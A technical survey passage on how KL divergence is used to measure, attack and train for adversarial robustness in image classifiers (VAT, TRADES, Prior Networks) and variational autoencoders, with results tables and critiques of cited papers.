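Classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. As the temperature example showed, dividing all the scores by a constant changes the probabilities but not the labels. Yu and colleagues tested how much this kind of scaling would distort their robustness score by multiplying and dividing the last layer of a small convolutional network by 100. They did this for an undefended network and one adversarially trained on PGD examples.

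| Last layer | Softmax score, undefended | Softmax score, PGD-trained | Normalised score, undefended | Normalised score, PGD-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.96 | 39.6 | 58.3 | 182.5 |
| Multiplied by 100 | 0.012 | 5.33 | 59.5 | 183.1 |
| Divided by 100 | 1,677.8 | 377,443.3 | 57.9 | 177.4 |

With softmax, dividing the undefended network's logits by 100 gives it a robustness score about 42 times that of the PGD-trained network at its original scale. Multiplying them by 100 lowers the robustness score, even though large logits shrink λ₁ and so make a network look more robust by that measure. The measures disagree because λ₁ depends on behavior close to x, where a saturated output barely changes, while the robustness score comes from a search over the whole budget, which can cross the decision boundary. Beyond the boundary, the divergence grows roughly in proportion to the logits.

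The normalised version replaces softmax with a rule that divides every class score by the largest absolute score, adds 1, and divides the results by their sum. A factor common to all scores cancels exactly in the first step, so the small remaining differences in the last two columns must come from the search or from rounding.

Dividing the class scores by their sum, instead of applying softmax, stops ψ from changing when every score is multiplied by the same constant. But ψ then changes when the same constant is added to every score, which has no effect on softmax probabilities. Suppose a two-class network gives a clean image scores of 3 and 2, and an attack reverses them. The normalised probabilities go from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.6, a divergence of 0.081 nats, so ψ, its reciprocal, is about 12. If we add 100 to both scores by changing the biases in the last layer, the attack still reverses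 the label, but the probabilities only go from 0.502 and 0.498 to the reverse, and ψ rises to about 21,000. Yu and colleagues tested only multiplying and dividing the scores.

### How the score compares with attack results

Yu and colleagues compared the normalised score with accuracy under two 30-step attacks, PGD and a version of CW with the same L-infinity limit. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results. Gradient regularisation is a defence that penalises steep changes in the loss.

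| Network | Training | Score | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | Ordinary | 58.3 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ConvNet | Gradient regularisation | 86.5 | 16.0% | 14.8% |
| ConvNet | PGD examples | 182.6 | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| ResNet18 | Ordinary | 67.9 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet18 | Gradient regularisation | 77.8 | 18.7% | 17.5% |
| ResNet18 | PGD examples | 162.7 | 44.3% | 43.1% |
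| DenseNet | Ordinary | 59.1 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| DenseNet | Gradient regularisation | 77.9 | 18.6% | 17.2% |
| DenseNet | PGD examples | 142.4 | 39.1% | 38.8% |

Within each architecture, the score ranks the three training methods in the same order as accuracy under attack, but this doesn't hold between architectures. The PGD-trained ConvNet has the highest score in the table, yet the PGD-trained ResNet18 is more than four points more accurate under both attacks. The networks with gradient regularisation show the same reversal. These figures don't support Yu and colleagues' claim that the score evaluates networks with different structures uniformly. Yu and colleagues also give an undefended ResNet18 a score of 110.9 in the rescaling test, rather than 67.9, without explaining the difference.

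Scores from different datasets are even less comparable. A PGD-trained ImageNet network scores about 230,000 and keeps 12.5% accuracy under CW, while a PGD-trained digit classifier scores 958 and keeps 90.3%. The normalisation may be responsible. With 1,000 classes, each normalised probability is typically near 0.001 and none can be much higher, so the divergence is always tiny.

The score does better on defensive distillation and gradient inhibition, two defences that make the gradient of the classification loss vanish. PGD follows that gradient, so it finds almost no adversarial examples. A distilled MNIST network had 97.1% accuracy under PGD but 0.0% under CW. Its score was 70.5, below the undefended network's 89.8, which correctly indicated that the defence was useless. CW also showed this, and both CW and the score use the class scores before softmax. The score's advantage over PGD therefore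 probably comes from bypassing softmax rather than from using KL divergence.

### Virtual adversarial training

Miyato and colleagues use the largest divergence within a budget as a penalty during training, this time with an L2 limit. Virtual adversarial training (VAT) minimises

loss on the labelled examples + α × average of KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y|x + r) ),

where r is the perturbation of length at most ε that produces the largest divergence, and the average runs over labelled and unlabelled inputs. The researchers fixed α at 1 in all their experiments and tuned only ε.

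The penalty uses the network's own current output in place of a true label, and Miyato and colleagues call this output a "virtual" label. They justify this by noting that the output should be close to the truth once the network has been trained on many labelled examples.

Unlabelled data help by showing where the inputs lie. The divergence is largest for inputs near a decision boundary, so the penalty is large when a boundary runs through a cluster of inputs. Training then moves the boundary towards a gap between clusters. In a two-dimensional demonstration, a small network at first gave different labels to points in the same cluster, and the penalty was highest along the boundary between those points.

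VAT finds r by power iteration, as the one-step spectral attack does, but *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* describes a shortcut that replaces each multiplication by G(x) with a single gradient of the divergence. Near x, the divergence is about ½rᵀG(x)r, and the gradient of this expression with respect to r is G(x)r. The gradient at a tiny displacement ξd is therefore about ξG(x)d.

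In the 2015 experiments, rounds of power iteration after the first made little difference, probably because G(x) has low rank. With two classes, a single multiplication by G(x) gives the leading eigenvector, up to its sign. With ten classes, it removes everything outside a space of at most nine dimensions. With one round, computing the gradient of the penalty takes at most three forward and backward passes through the network.

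Two simplifications improved the 2015 method's results. When updating the network's weights, the method treats r as fixed, although r depends on them, because the derivative of r was too unstable to be useful. It also treats the clean output as fixed, so the update accounts only for changes in the perturbed output.

The 2015 paper tested VAT on two artificial two-class problems, each with 16 training points in 100 dimensions. Only VAT and ordinary adversarial training consistently found the intended boundary on both problems. Random perturbations of a fixed size worked on only one of them. A small divergence was not enough by itself. At the start of training, the penalty was nearly zero because the network gave almost the same probabilities everywhere. Other methods could also reach a small divergence by smoothing the output globally, but they lost accuracy.

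On MNIST, VAT beat every method in the 2015 comparison except one by Rasmus and colleagues, with both full and partial labels. The 2017 version added a second penalty on uncertain predictions, and Miyato and colleagues reported the best semi-supervised results of the time on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. These results are for accuracy on clean images, so they do not show that the networks resist attacks.

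### TRADES

TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and co-authors proposed in 2019, applies a similar penalty to make networks resist attacks. It starts from a split of the robust error, the share of inputs on which some permitted perturbation makes the network wrong. The network is either wrong on the clean input already, or right on the clean input but close enough to a decision boundary for an attacker to cross it. Hence

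robust error = clean error + boundary error.

In *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024) trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD examples and another with TRADES, then attacked both with AutoAttack. The PGD-trained network had a clean error of 15.90% and a boundary error of 36.15%, compared with 17.35% and 33.69% for the TRADES network. TRADES therefore had a clean error 1.45 points higher and a boundary error 2.46 points lower, so its robust error, the sum of the two, was about one point lower.

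Counting boundary errors gives no useful gradient, because the count jumps when a label flips. TRADES uses KL divergence as a smooth substitute and minimises

cross-entropy on the clean image + (1/λ) × KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y|x′) ),

where x′ is the most divergent image found within an L-infinity budget. The factor 1/λ sets the balance between the two errors. At zero, the method reduces to ordinary training. If the factor is very large, the penalty dominates, and a network can satisfy it completely by giving every image the same probabilities.

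The torchattacks library includes the search for x′ as a standalone attack. It runs PGD on the divergence, by default with ten steps of 2/255 per pixel value and a budget of 8/255. The search starts from a slightly noisy copy of the clean image because the gradient at the clean image is zero, so PGD starting there would leave the image unchanged.

Fakorede and colleagues trained six pairs of networks and repeated each experiment three times with different random seeds. The Wide ResNet in the table is larger than ResNet-18.

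| Network and dataset | PGD training: clean | PGD training: AutoAttack | TRADES: clean | TRADES: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 84.10% | 47.95% | 82.65% | 48.96% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 86.23% | 51.92% | 84.70% | 53.07% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 78.76% | 43.23% | 80.42% | 43.96% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 56.59% | 24.07% | 56.96% | 24.65% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 92.57% | 45.95% | 90.83% | 46.45% |
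| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 48.83% | 17.91% | 49.11% | 16.82% |

TRADES was 0.5 to 1.2 points more accurate under AutoAttack in five pairs and 1.1 points less accurate on Tiny ImageNet. Its clean accuracy was lower in three pairs and higher in the others, so it did not always trade clean accuracy for robustness.

### Text, where words have no natural norm

Words are discrete, so an attacker cannot change one by a small amount as they can a pixel. Methods for text therefore perturb word embeddings, the vectors that a network assigns to words. SMART, a 2020 method by Jiang and colleagues for adapting language models to new tasks, limits the size of this perturbation and penalises the symmetric KL between the outputs with and without it. *Uncertainty Sentence Sampling by Virtual Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) applies the VAT divergence and its power iteration to sentences.

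The KL part of these methods transfers easily to text because text classifiers also output class probabilities. The norm transfers less well because its meaning depends on the scale of the embeddings. If we multiply all the embeddings by ten and divide the next layer's weights by ten, the network computes the same outputs, but a perturbation of a given length has only a tenth of its former effect. A budget in embedding space therefore cannot be compared between networks the way 8/255 can for images. The perturbed vectors also rarely match any real word, so a small divergence within the budget doesn't directly show how the output changes when someone edits the text.

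### KL divergence as an attack objective

A good training penalty can still be a poor attack objective. Fakorede and colleagues ran PGD with three objectives against the two ResNet-18 networks from the CIFAR-10 comparison. Each attack took 20 steps within an L-infinity budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), and lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The third objective is their own measure, similar to a standard deviation, which shrinks as the other classes' probabilities approach that of the correct class.

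| Objective | Accuracy of the PGD-trained network | Accuracy of the TRADES network |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 52.78% | 52.82% |
| Standard-deviation measure | 53.95% | 54.32% |
| KL divergence | 68.03% | 68.87% |

The KL attack was by far the weakest. With the same budget, the cross-entropy attack reduced the PGD-trained network's accuracy by 31 points, while the KL attack reduced it by only 16. Testing the TRADES network with the KL attack alone would overestimate its accuracy under AutoAttack by about 20 points.

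The gradients help explain this. Let p be the clean probabilities and q the perturbed ones. *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (Cui, Tian and colleagues, 2023) derives an expression for the gradient of KL(p ‖ q) with respect to the perturbed class scores that simplifies to q − p. For cross-entropy, the gradient is q − y, where y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. When the network is certain of the correct class, p is nearly equal to y, so the two gradients nearly coincide. When it is uncertain, they differ, most of all at the start of the attack, where q = p and the KL gradient is zero.

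The KL attack's objective also does not depend on whether the network's answer is wrong. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.6. Lowering this to 0.45 makes the prediction wrong and produces a divergence of 0.045 nats. Raising it to 0.99 makes the network more confident in the right answer and produces 1.18 nats, 26 times as much.

If the class scores are linear in the input, the initial noise determines the direction of the search. When the noise raises the probability of the correct class, q − p is positive for that class and every later step raises that probability further. This happens half the time. It fits the experiment, in which KL did about half the damage of cross-entropy, but a ten-class deep network may not behave like a linear one. Fakorede and colleagues did not investigate the cause. Images that the network misclassified at the start may also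 contribute to the difference, since moving the output away from a wrong answer can produce the right one.

This explanation could be tested by checking whether the correct class's probability rose during the failed attacks. The one-step spectral attack avoids the problem by checking the loss.

TRADES trains on examples from the KL attack, which is weak, but its network was as accurate as the PGD-trained one under the cross-entropy attack. A training penalty on divergence can use steps in either direction, because a network with a small divergence has to keep its output stable in both directions.

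### Which output distribution to attack

A targeted KL attack avoids the problem of direction because the attacker specifies the target output. *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2019) uses such attacks on Prior Networks, which estimate their own uncertainty. A Prior Network outputs a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible lists of class probabilities. The distribution has one positive parameter per class, called a concentration. Dividing each concentration by the sum of all the concentrations gives the ordinary class probabilities, and a larger sum means greater certainty in those probabilities.

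Malinin and Gales trained these networks to give the correct class on attacked images while reporting high uncertainty, so that a detector could flag them. A successful attack must change the predicted class and make the uncertainty look normal. They tried two such attacks. Each swaps the two most likely classes in the network's output to form a target, then minimises the KL divergence to that target. One attack compares class probabilities and the other compares whole Dirichlet distributions.

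The second version specifies more of the attacker's target output, because it also fixes the sum of the concentrations. But the attack on class probabilities was better at both changing the prediction and evading detection. Malinin and Gales suggest that two sharp Dirichlet distributions centred on different classes hardly overlap, so the divergence between them is hard to reduce.

Their training targets show the difference in scale. For a clean image, the target concentration is 101 for the correct class and 1 for each of the others. With ten classes, swapping the correct class's concentration with that of another class gives a KL divergence of 4.2 nats between the class probabilities and about 519 nats between the Dirichlet distributions, although the predicted label changes in the same way. A divergence figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of the network's distributions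 it compares.

Even the better attack needed many steps. Malinin and Gales measured how often an attack both changed the prediction and evaded detection. They set the detector so that it wrongly flagged clean images at the same rate as attacks achieved this joint success. On CIFAR-10, the joint success rate against Prior Networks was 0.25 after 1,000 steps, compared with the maximum of 0.5 for the other defences they tested. The main comparison used L-infinity attacks, and L2 versions were slightly more successful. They did not adapt the CW attack to Prior Networks, so a stronger attack may exist.

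### What KL contributes as a training loss

During TRADES training, the KL penalty changes both the clean and the perturbed output. Cui and colleagues show that its gradient with respect to the perturbed scores is that of a cross-entropy loss with the clean probabilities as soft labels, and that its gradient with respect to the clean scores is that of a weighted squared error. For each pair of classes, this error compares the gap between their scores on the clean image with the same gap on the perturbed image, weighted by the product of their clean probabilities.

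These weights approach zero when the network's outputs saturate. If a two-class network gives a probability of 0.999 on the clean image and 0.5 on the perturbed one, the gradient is about 0.007 on the clean score and 0.499 on the perturbed score, so the penalty corrects almost only the perturbed output. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the gradients are about 0.195 and 0.2, so the penalty moves both outputs toward each other.

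VAT holds the clean output fixed and so discards the squared-error part. This improved VAT's results, but Cui and colleagues consider it a defect. Their main example is knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a larger one whose output stays fixed. They restored the missing gradient by letting the squared error act on the other output as well. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 71.03% to 71.80% in distillation, but robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose only from 30.20% to 30.42% in adversarial training.

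A second change improved robustness more. Cui and colleagues replaced each image's own probabilities in the weights with the average probabilities for its class, computed at a temperature of 4. This raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 31.91% and clean accuracy from 62.69% to 65.76%. They argue that an image's own probabilities distort training when the network misclassifies it. Saturation may matter too, since averaging and a higher temperature both prevent the weights from vanishing. At a temperature of 1, clean accuracy was only 59.99% and accuracy under AutoAttack was 31.35%.

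Strengthening the penalty can still trade clean accuracy for robustness. When Cui and colleagues raised the coefficient of the squared-error part from 3 to 5, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 31.29% to 31.91%, but clean accuracy fell from 67.52% to 65.76%. Raising the coefficient further to 6 lowered both.

Later methods combine KL with other losses. Fakorede and colleagues added their standard-deviation measure to TRADES, which raised the Wide ResNet's accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.07% to 54.21% and its clean accuracy from 84.70% to 85.37%. *D2R* (2025) trains a target network alongside a guide network, using cross-entropy, KL and squared error. The paper reports better robustness than with squared error alone and attributes the improvement to KL's sensitivity to subtle changes in probability.

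More training data had a much larger effect than any of these changes to the loss. Cui and colleagues took an existing method that trains with KL on 50 million generated images and replaced only the KL term with their improved version. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack from 38.83% to 39.18%, which they reported as a record on RobustBench at the time. Their best result without generated images was 32.53%. On CIFAR-10, with 20 million generated images, the new loss raised accuracy from 67.31% to 67.75%, while their best network without generated images reached 57.62%.

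## Variational autoencoders: comparing the encoder's distributions over latent codes

A variational autoencoder (VAE) encodes an image as a probability distribution over latent codes and rebuilds the image from one of those codes. An attacker can therefore compare the distribution for a clean image with the one for a perturbed image, as with a classifier's probabilities.

For each image x, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every coordinate of the latent code z. These define a Gaussian distribution q(z|x) with independent coordinates. The network draws a code from this distribution and passes it to the decoder. Training maximises

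average log-likelihood of x given z − β × KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ),

where p(z) is the prior, usually a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. The standard VAE has β = 1, and a β-VAE uses some other value.

The two terms push σ in opposite directions. A small σ makes the rebuilt image more accurate because the decoder receives an almost exact code. The KL term pushes μ towards 0 and σ towards 1, where the code contains no information about the image. Training therefore tends to make σ small in coordinates whose exact values affect the decoder's output and leave it near 1 in coordinates that do not affect the output.

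### KL between two Gaussian codes

Let the encoder output μ and σ for the clean image and μ′ and σ′ for the perturbed one. The divergence from clean to perturbed has a closed form, summed over the latent coordinates:

KL = Σ [ ln(σ′/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ′)²) / (2σ′²) − ½ ].

If the perturbation moves only the mean, each coordinate contributes (μ − μ′)²/(2σ²). A shift of 0.1 in one coordinate contributes 0.005 nats when σ is 1 and 50 nats when σ is 0.01. The two Gaussians overlap almost completely when σ is 1, with a total variation of 0.04, but hardly overlap when σ is 0.01, because their centres are then ten standard deviations apart.

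A change in σ alone also produces a divergence, whose size depends strongly on the direction. If σ rises from 0.01 to 0.1 while the mean stays fixed, the divergence is 1.8 nats from clean to perturbed and 47.2 nats from perturbed to clean.

The divergence therefore depends on the standard deviation σ that the encoder outputs for each latent dimension. If we divide every σ by 10 and leave the means and the decoder unchanged, the decoder still rebuilds the same image from each mean, but the KL for any given shift of the means is 100 times as large. An encoder whose σ is too small looks more fragile by this measure. A classifier's temperature affects its divergence in a similar way.

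Still, σ contains useful information about the decoder. During training, the decoder receives codes scattered around μ with spread σ and has to rebuild the same image from all of them. A shift much smaller than σ should do little harm, while a shift of many σ takes the code outside the region where the decoder learned to rebuild that image. The L2 distance between two means does not take σ into account.

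L2 distance also depends on the scale of the codes, which is arbitrary. If we multiply all the means and standard deviations by 10 and divide the decoder's first-layer weights by 10, the VAE reconstructs the same images. The L2 distance between any two codes grows tenfold, but the KL divergence between their distributions stays the same.

KL divergence doesn't account for the decoder's behaviour far from the clean code. Two Gaussians with equal σ have a divergence of 50 nats when their means are 10σ apart and 800 nats when their means are 40σ apart. The Gaussians barely overlap in either case, and we can't tell from the extra 750 nats whether the reconstructed image changed any further.

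### Steering the code towards a target

Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, tried to make a VAE rebuild a chosen target image from a slightly altered original. They first minimised the distance between the rebuilt image and the target, but this only blurred the reconstruction. They then attacked the latent code instead, minimising

Δ( code of x + δ, code of the target ) + C‖δ‖,

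where C sets the penalty on large perturbations. For ordinary autoencoders, which encode each image as a single vector, L2 distance was good enough as Δ. For VAEs, they report that KL divergence "worked better", though they give no figures for the comparison. The role of σ suggests a reason. To make the decoder produce the target, the attacker has to match a coordinate with σ = 0.01 far more exactly than one with σ = 1, and L2 weights errors in both equally.

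The researchers attacked 25 pairs of images from each of two datasets, MNIST digits and SVHN house numbers, with 100 values of C per pair. For each attack they recorded two L2 distances, one from the perturbed image to the original and one from the reconstructed image to the target. They used KL divergence to search for perturbations but judged the results only by these distances.

Reconstructions moved towards the target roughly in proportion to the size of the perturbation, until they matched it about as well as the VAE allowed. Perturbations of the size that fools classifiers left the reconstructions almost unchanged. Tabacof and colleagues found no point where a small increase in distortion suddenly made the attack succeed, though they had hoped to find one.

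In the same experiment on classifiers, the probability of the target class did jump suddenly, but the plot of its log-odds was nearly a straight line. Much of the apparent difference between classifiers and autoencoders therefore comes from the classifier's softmax step.

Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, summarize this trade-off in a single number. They plot the distance between the reconstruction and the target against the size of the perturbation, scale both axes to run from 0 to 1, and compute the area under the curve. A large area means that even a large perturbation brings the reconstruction little closer to the target, so the network resists the attack.

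They compared an attack that minimises latent KL with one that minimises the L2 distance between the reconstructed image and the target. The networks included DRAW, a recurrent VAE that builds an image over several steps and can use attention to work on one patch at a time. The table gives the area times 100, averaged over digits, house numbers and faces.

| Network | Attack on latent KL | Attack on rebuilt image |
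|---|---|---|
| VAE, fully connected | 25 | 27 |
| VAE, convolutional | 27 | 33 |
| DRAW, 1 step, no attention | 19 | 27 |
| DRAW, 1 step, attention | 33 | 37 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | 75 | 26 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, attention | 95 | 47 |

The latent attack is slightly stronger on the first four networks and far weaker on the two with 16 steps. An attacker can use whichever method works better, so robustness should be judged by the lower figure in each row. By this measure, the 16-step DRAW without attention is no more robust than a simple VAE, although it would look three times as resistant if only the latent attack were tested.

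Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that both recurrence and attention improve resistance. The lower figures support this, although they show a much smaller gain from recurrence than the latent attack alone does. Going from 1 step to 16 raises the lower figure from 33 to 47 with attention and from 19 to 26 without it. Without attention, the area under the image attack stays about the same, at 27 and 26. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues do not settle what makes a particular network or dataset hard to attack.

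### The attacker's final divergence as a score

A targeted attacker tries to bring KL down to zero, so the lowest value the attacker reaches might serve as a measure of robustness. In *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019) have the attacker minimise KL plus λ‖δ‖₂, and they take a higher final loss as a sign of a more robust VAE.

They argue that robustness requires two kinds of smoothness. Small changes to the image should cause only small changes in the code, and small changes in the code should cause only small changes in the reconstruction. Training an encoder with almost no noise encourages neither. The encoder can then act like a lookup table, in which neighbouring codes stand for unrelated images. Noise in the code forces the decoder to produce similar reconstructions from neighbouring codes.

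To encourage this, they penalise total correlation, the KL divergence between the overall distribution of codes and the distribution the codes would have if the latent coordinates were independent. They apply the penalty, with weight β, to a single-layer VAE and to Seatbelt-VAE, their hierarchical model with several layers of latent variables.

In tests on images of chairs and 3D faces, the attacker's loss on Seatbelt-VAE was about ten million times as large at the largest β as without the penalty, while the negative log-likelihood of the target image, given the attacked code, only doubled. Both increases suggest greater robustness.

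The ten-million-fold rise is hard to interpret as robustness alone. If the attacker leaves the image unchanged, the loss is the KL divergence between the original's code and the target's. The final loss cannot exceed this value unless the search increases the loss, so the divergence between unperturbed images must also have become enormous. KL grows with 1/σ², so dividing σ by about 3,200 while the means stay fixed would be enough to multiply it by ten million.

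Willetts and colleagues also tested classifiers that take the latent code as input. This test does not depend on the scale of KL, and its results are much easier to interpret. On SVHN, the classifier's accuracy under an attack on the code was 15% with a plain VAE, 46% with the penalised single-layer VAE and 57% with Seatbelt-VAE. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 16%, 26% and 39%. The penalised networks were more robust by this test as well.

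In many of their single-layer tests, the attacker's loss began to fall again at very large β. They point out that a large β makes accurate reconstruction matter less in training. In the extreme case, the encoder ignores the image and outputs the same distribution every time. That encoder would count as completely vulnerable to a targeted attack, which reaches a KL of zero without changing the image, and as perfectly robust to an untargeted attack, which can't raise the KL above zero.

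### Pushing the code away from its clean value

In their 2022 comparison of attacks, Kuzina and colleagues credit the untargeted attack on the encoder with symmetric KL to their own 2021 paper. But the untargeted attack in that paper uses a simpler objective. It maximises ‖Jδ‖², where J contains the derivatives of the encoder's mean with respect to the image. This is the squared L2 shift of the mean in a linear approximation, and it ignores σ. The 2021 paper uses symmetric KL for targeted attacks and to measure the change in the code afterwards.

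In the 2021 experiments on Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, the symmetric KL between clean and attacked codes fell as β increased, which suggests a more robust encoder. But in targeted attacks, the reconstructions of the perturbed images still resembled the target more than the original. Raising β from 0.5 to 10 also reduced the average KL between the encoder's distributions and the prior from 22.5 to 3.9 nats. When all the distributions are closer to the same prior, even unrelated images have similar distributions, so a small latent KL can correspond to a large change of content.

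In a second example, Kuzina and colleagues used face photographs to attack NVAE, a deep VAE with many layers of latent variables. They made 45 perturbed images from 15 originals and three targets, and varied how many of the top latent layers the attack tried to match. The average symmetric KL ranged from 270 to 803.

| Top layers attacked | Symmetric KL from the clean code | Similarity to the original's reconstruction | Similarity to the target's reconstruction |
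|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 281 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 328 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 803 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

The attack on eight layers produced the largest KL divergence, but its reconstructions were the most similar to the original's and the least similar to the target's. Part of the rise in KL may come from adding up more layers. The researchers also assume that lower layers encode the fine details of an image. If so, an attack can greatly increase the KL by shifting many precisely coded details without changing much of what a person would notice.

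### Why the 2022 experiments score reconstructions

In the 2022 paper, Kuzina and colleagues maximise symmetric KL but report the similarity between the clean and attacked reconstructions. A low similarity means the attack succeeded. They measure similarity with the multi-scale structural similarity index (MSSSIM), which compares images at several resolutions and approximates human perception better than pixel distance does.

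There are good reasons to score the attack by its effect on reconstructions. The attacker aims to spoil the picture, and KL between codes does not involve the decoder. Reconstructions, unlike KL values, are also comparable between VAEs with different values of σ. Finally, the defence tested in the paper replaces the encoder's Gaussian with the output of a random sampling process, so the closed form for KL no longer applies.

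Within one VAE, a larger perturbation budget tends to both raise the KL and worsen the reconstruction. A larger budget can never lower the maximum achievable KL, and raising the L-infinity budget from 0.1 to 0.2 on MNIST reduced reconstruction similarity from 0.70 to 0.36. But when the attack or the network changes, a higher KL does not guarantee a worse reconstruction.

An appendix compares KL in both directions, symmetric KL and the plain L2 distance between means as attack objectives on MNIST and Fashion MNIST. No objective consistently did the most damage in either targeted or untargeted attacks. Tabacof and his co-authors preferred KL to L2, but this later comparison does not show that KL is generally better.

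### Correcting the code with a Markov chain

Kuzina and colleagues suspected that attacks push the code into a region that is improbable given the image. Their defence moves it back using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. These methods sample from a distribution by taking a long series of random steps, and HMC uses gradients to choose the steps.

The chain starts at a code that the encoder gives for the attacked image, then favours codes that are likely under the prior and decode to something close to that image. Because the attacked image still looks like the original, such codes should mostly decode to something like the original too. In effect, the defence uses the decoder to correct the encoder's mistake without retraining.

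They tested it on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and Color MNIST, in which each digit has one of seven colours. They attacked 50 images from each dataset, each from ten random starting points, with 50 steps of projected gradient descent. The table shows the similarity between clean and attacked reconstructions for a standard VAE.

| Dataset | L-infinity budget | Without HMC | With HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
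| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Color MNIST | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| Color MNIST | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.90 |

HMC improved the reconstructions in every case, a little on clothing and a lot on coloured digits. It also helped NVAE on MNIST and on faces, where the researchers used smaller budgets of 0.05 and 0.1 because noise is easier to see in photographs. Raising β helped less reliably. At a budget of 0.1, the best β-VAE scored 0.75 on MNIST, which was better than the standard VAE, but 0.52 on Fashion MNIST, which was worse.

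A reconstruction can score well even when the latent code is only partly restored. The researchers also trained linear classifiers on the latent codes and attacked these classifiers directly, using classification loss. On Color MNIST at a budget of 0.1, HMC raised colour accuracy from 6% to 68%, but digit accuracy only from 4% to 16%. The perturbations differ from those in the table because the attack was different, but the correction still recovers colour much better than shape.

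The defence also reduces accuracy on clean digits, from 90% to 76% on MNIST and from 100% to 42% on Color MNIST. The abstract's claim that performance does not decrease on inputs without an attack is true of reconstruction error, which fell from 578.7 to 478.1 on MNIST, but not of accuracy. HMC is also slow. For NVAE on faces, 1,000 steps increased the time per image from 0.4 to 63 seconds.

These tests assume that the attacker doesn't know about the defence. In another test, the attacker also ran the chain during the search and maximised the L2 distance between sampled codes. The attack became much harder, and the reconstructions stayed about as similar to each other as the input images were. With very large budgets, the search began to change the digit, turning a 4 into a 0 or a 9. The change in output was then correct, because the image showed a different digit.

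### What the lemma about small perturbations covers

The 2022 paper supports its defence with a theoretical result, Lemma 1, which is easy to misread as a guarantee about the encoder. It says that

KL( p(z|x) ‖ p(z|x + δ) )

shrinks faster than ‖δ‖ as δ approaches zero. The proof is like the derivation of the Fisher matrix, in which the first-order term also vanishes.

The distribution p(z|x) in this formula is the true posterior, which follows from the decoder and the prior by Bayes' rule. The encoder's q(z|x) only approximates it. An attack on the encoder changes q(z|x), and the lemma does not bound that change.

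The lemma also does not give a size below which a perturbation counts as small. Divergences of 10‖δ‖² and 10,000,000‖δ‖² both satisfy it. Kuzina and colleagues note that the result holds only for asymptotically small perturbations, so we can't use it to predict what happens at budgets of 0.1 or 0.2.

They use the lemma to bound the total variation between the chain's distribution for the attacked image and the encoder's distribution for the clean one. The bound is the sum of three terms: the chain's remaining distance from the true posterior, a term for the lemma's divergence, and √(K/2), where K is the KL between the encoder's distribution and the true posterior on the clean image. Total variation never exceeds 1, so the bound is informative only if the sum is below 1. If K is 2 nats or more, the last term alone is at least 1, and running the chain longer cannot make the bound informative.

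### Two ways to measure a small step

For steps small enough to approximate the encoder linearly, we can ask which direction changes its output most. Khan and Storkey (2023), in *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry*, answer this with a matrix that plays the same role as the Fisher matrix of a classifier. They criticise the 2021 untargeted attack for using only the derivatives of the mean, and add those of the standard deviation:

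G_KS = Σ ( ∇μⱼ ∇μⱼᵀ + ∇σⱼ ∇σⱼᵀ ),

where the sum runs over the latent coordinates j. To derive it, they write a sampled code as μ + σu, where u is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. They differentiate this with respect to the image and average the squared change over u, which removes the cross terms.

Expanding the Gaussian KL formula to second order gives a different matrix. The divergence is about ½δᵀG_KL δ, with

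G_KL = Σ (1/σⱼ²) ( ∇μⱼ ∇μⱼᵀ + 2 ∇σⱼ ∇σⱼᵀ ).

KL thus divides each coordinate's contribution by its variance and gives changes in σ twice the weight of changes in μ. The matrix that Khan and Storkey use, G_KS, corresponds to the 2-Wasserstein distance instead. For Gaussians with independent coordinates, the square of this distance is ‖μ − μ′‖² + ‖σ − σ′‖², which is δᵀG_KS δ for small δ. Willetts and his co-authors also tried this distance as an attack objective.

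The two matrices can lead to entirely different perturbations. For example, suppose an encoder has two inputs, two latent coordinates and constant standard deviations. The mean of coordinate 1 moves by 1 for each unit change in the first input, and σ₁ = 1. The mean of coordinate 2 moves by 0.1 for each unit change in the second input, and σ₂ = 0.01.

| Step of length 0.1 | Shift of the mean | δᵀG_KS δ | KL divergence |
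|---|---|---|---|
| Along the first input | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.005 nats |
| Along the second input | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.5 nats |

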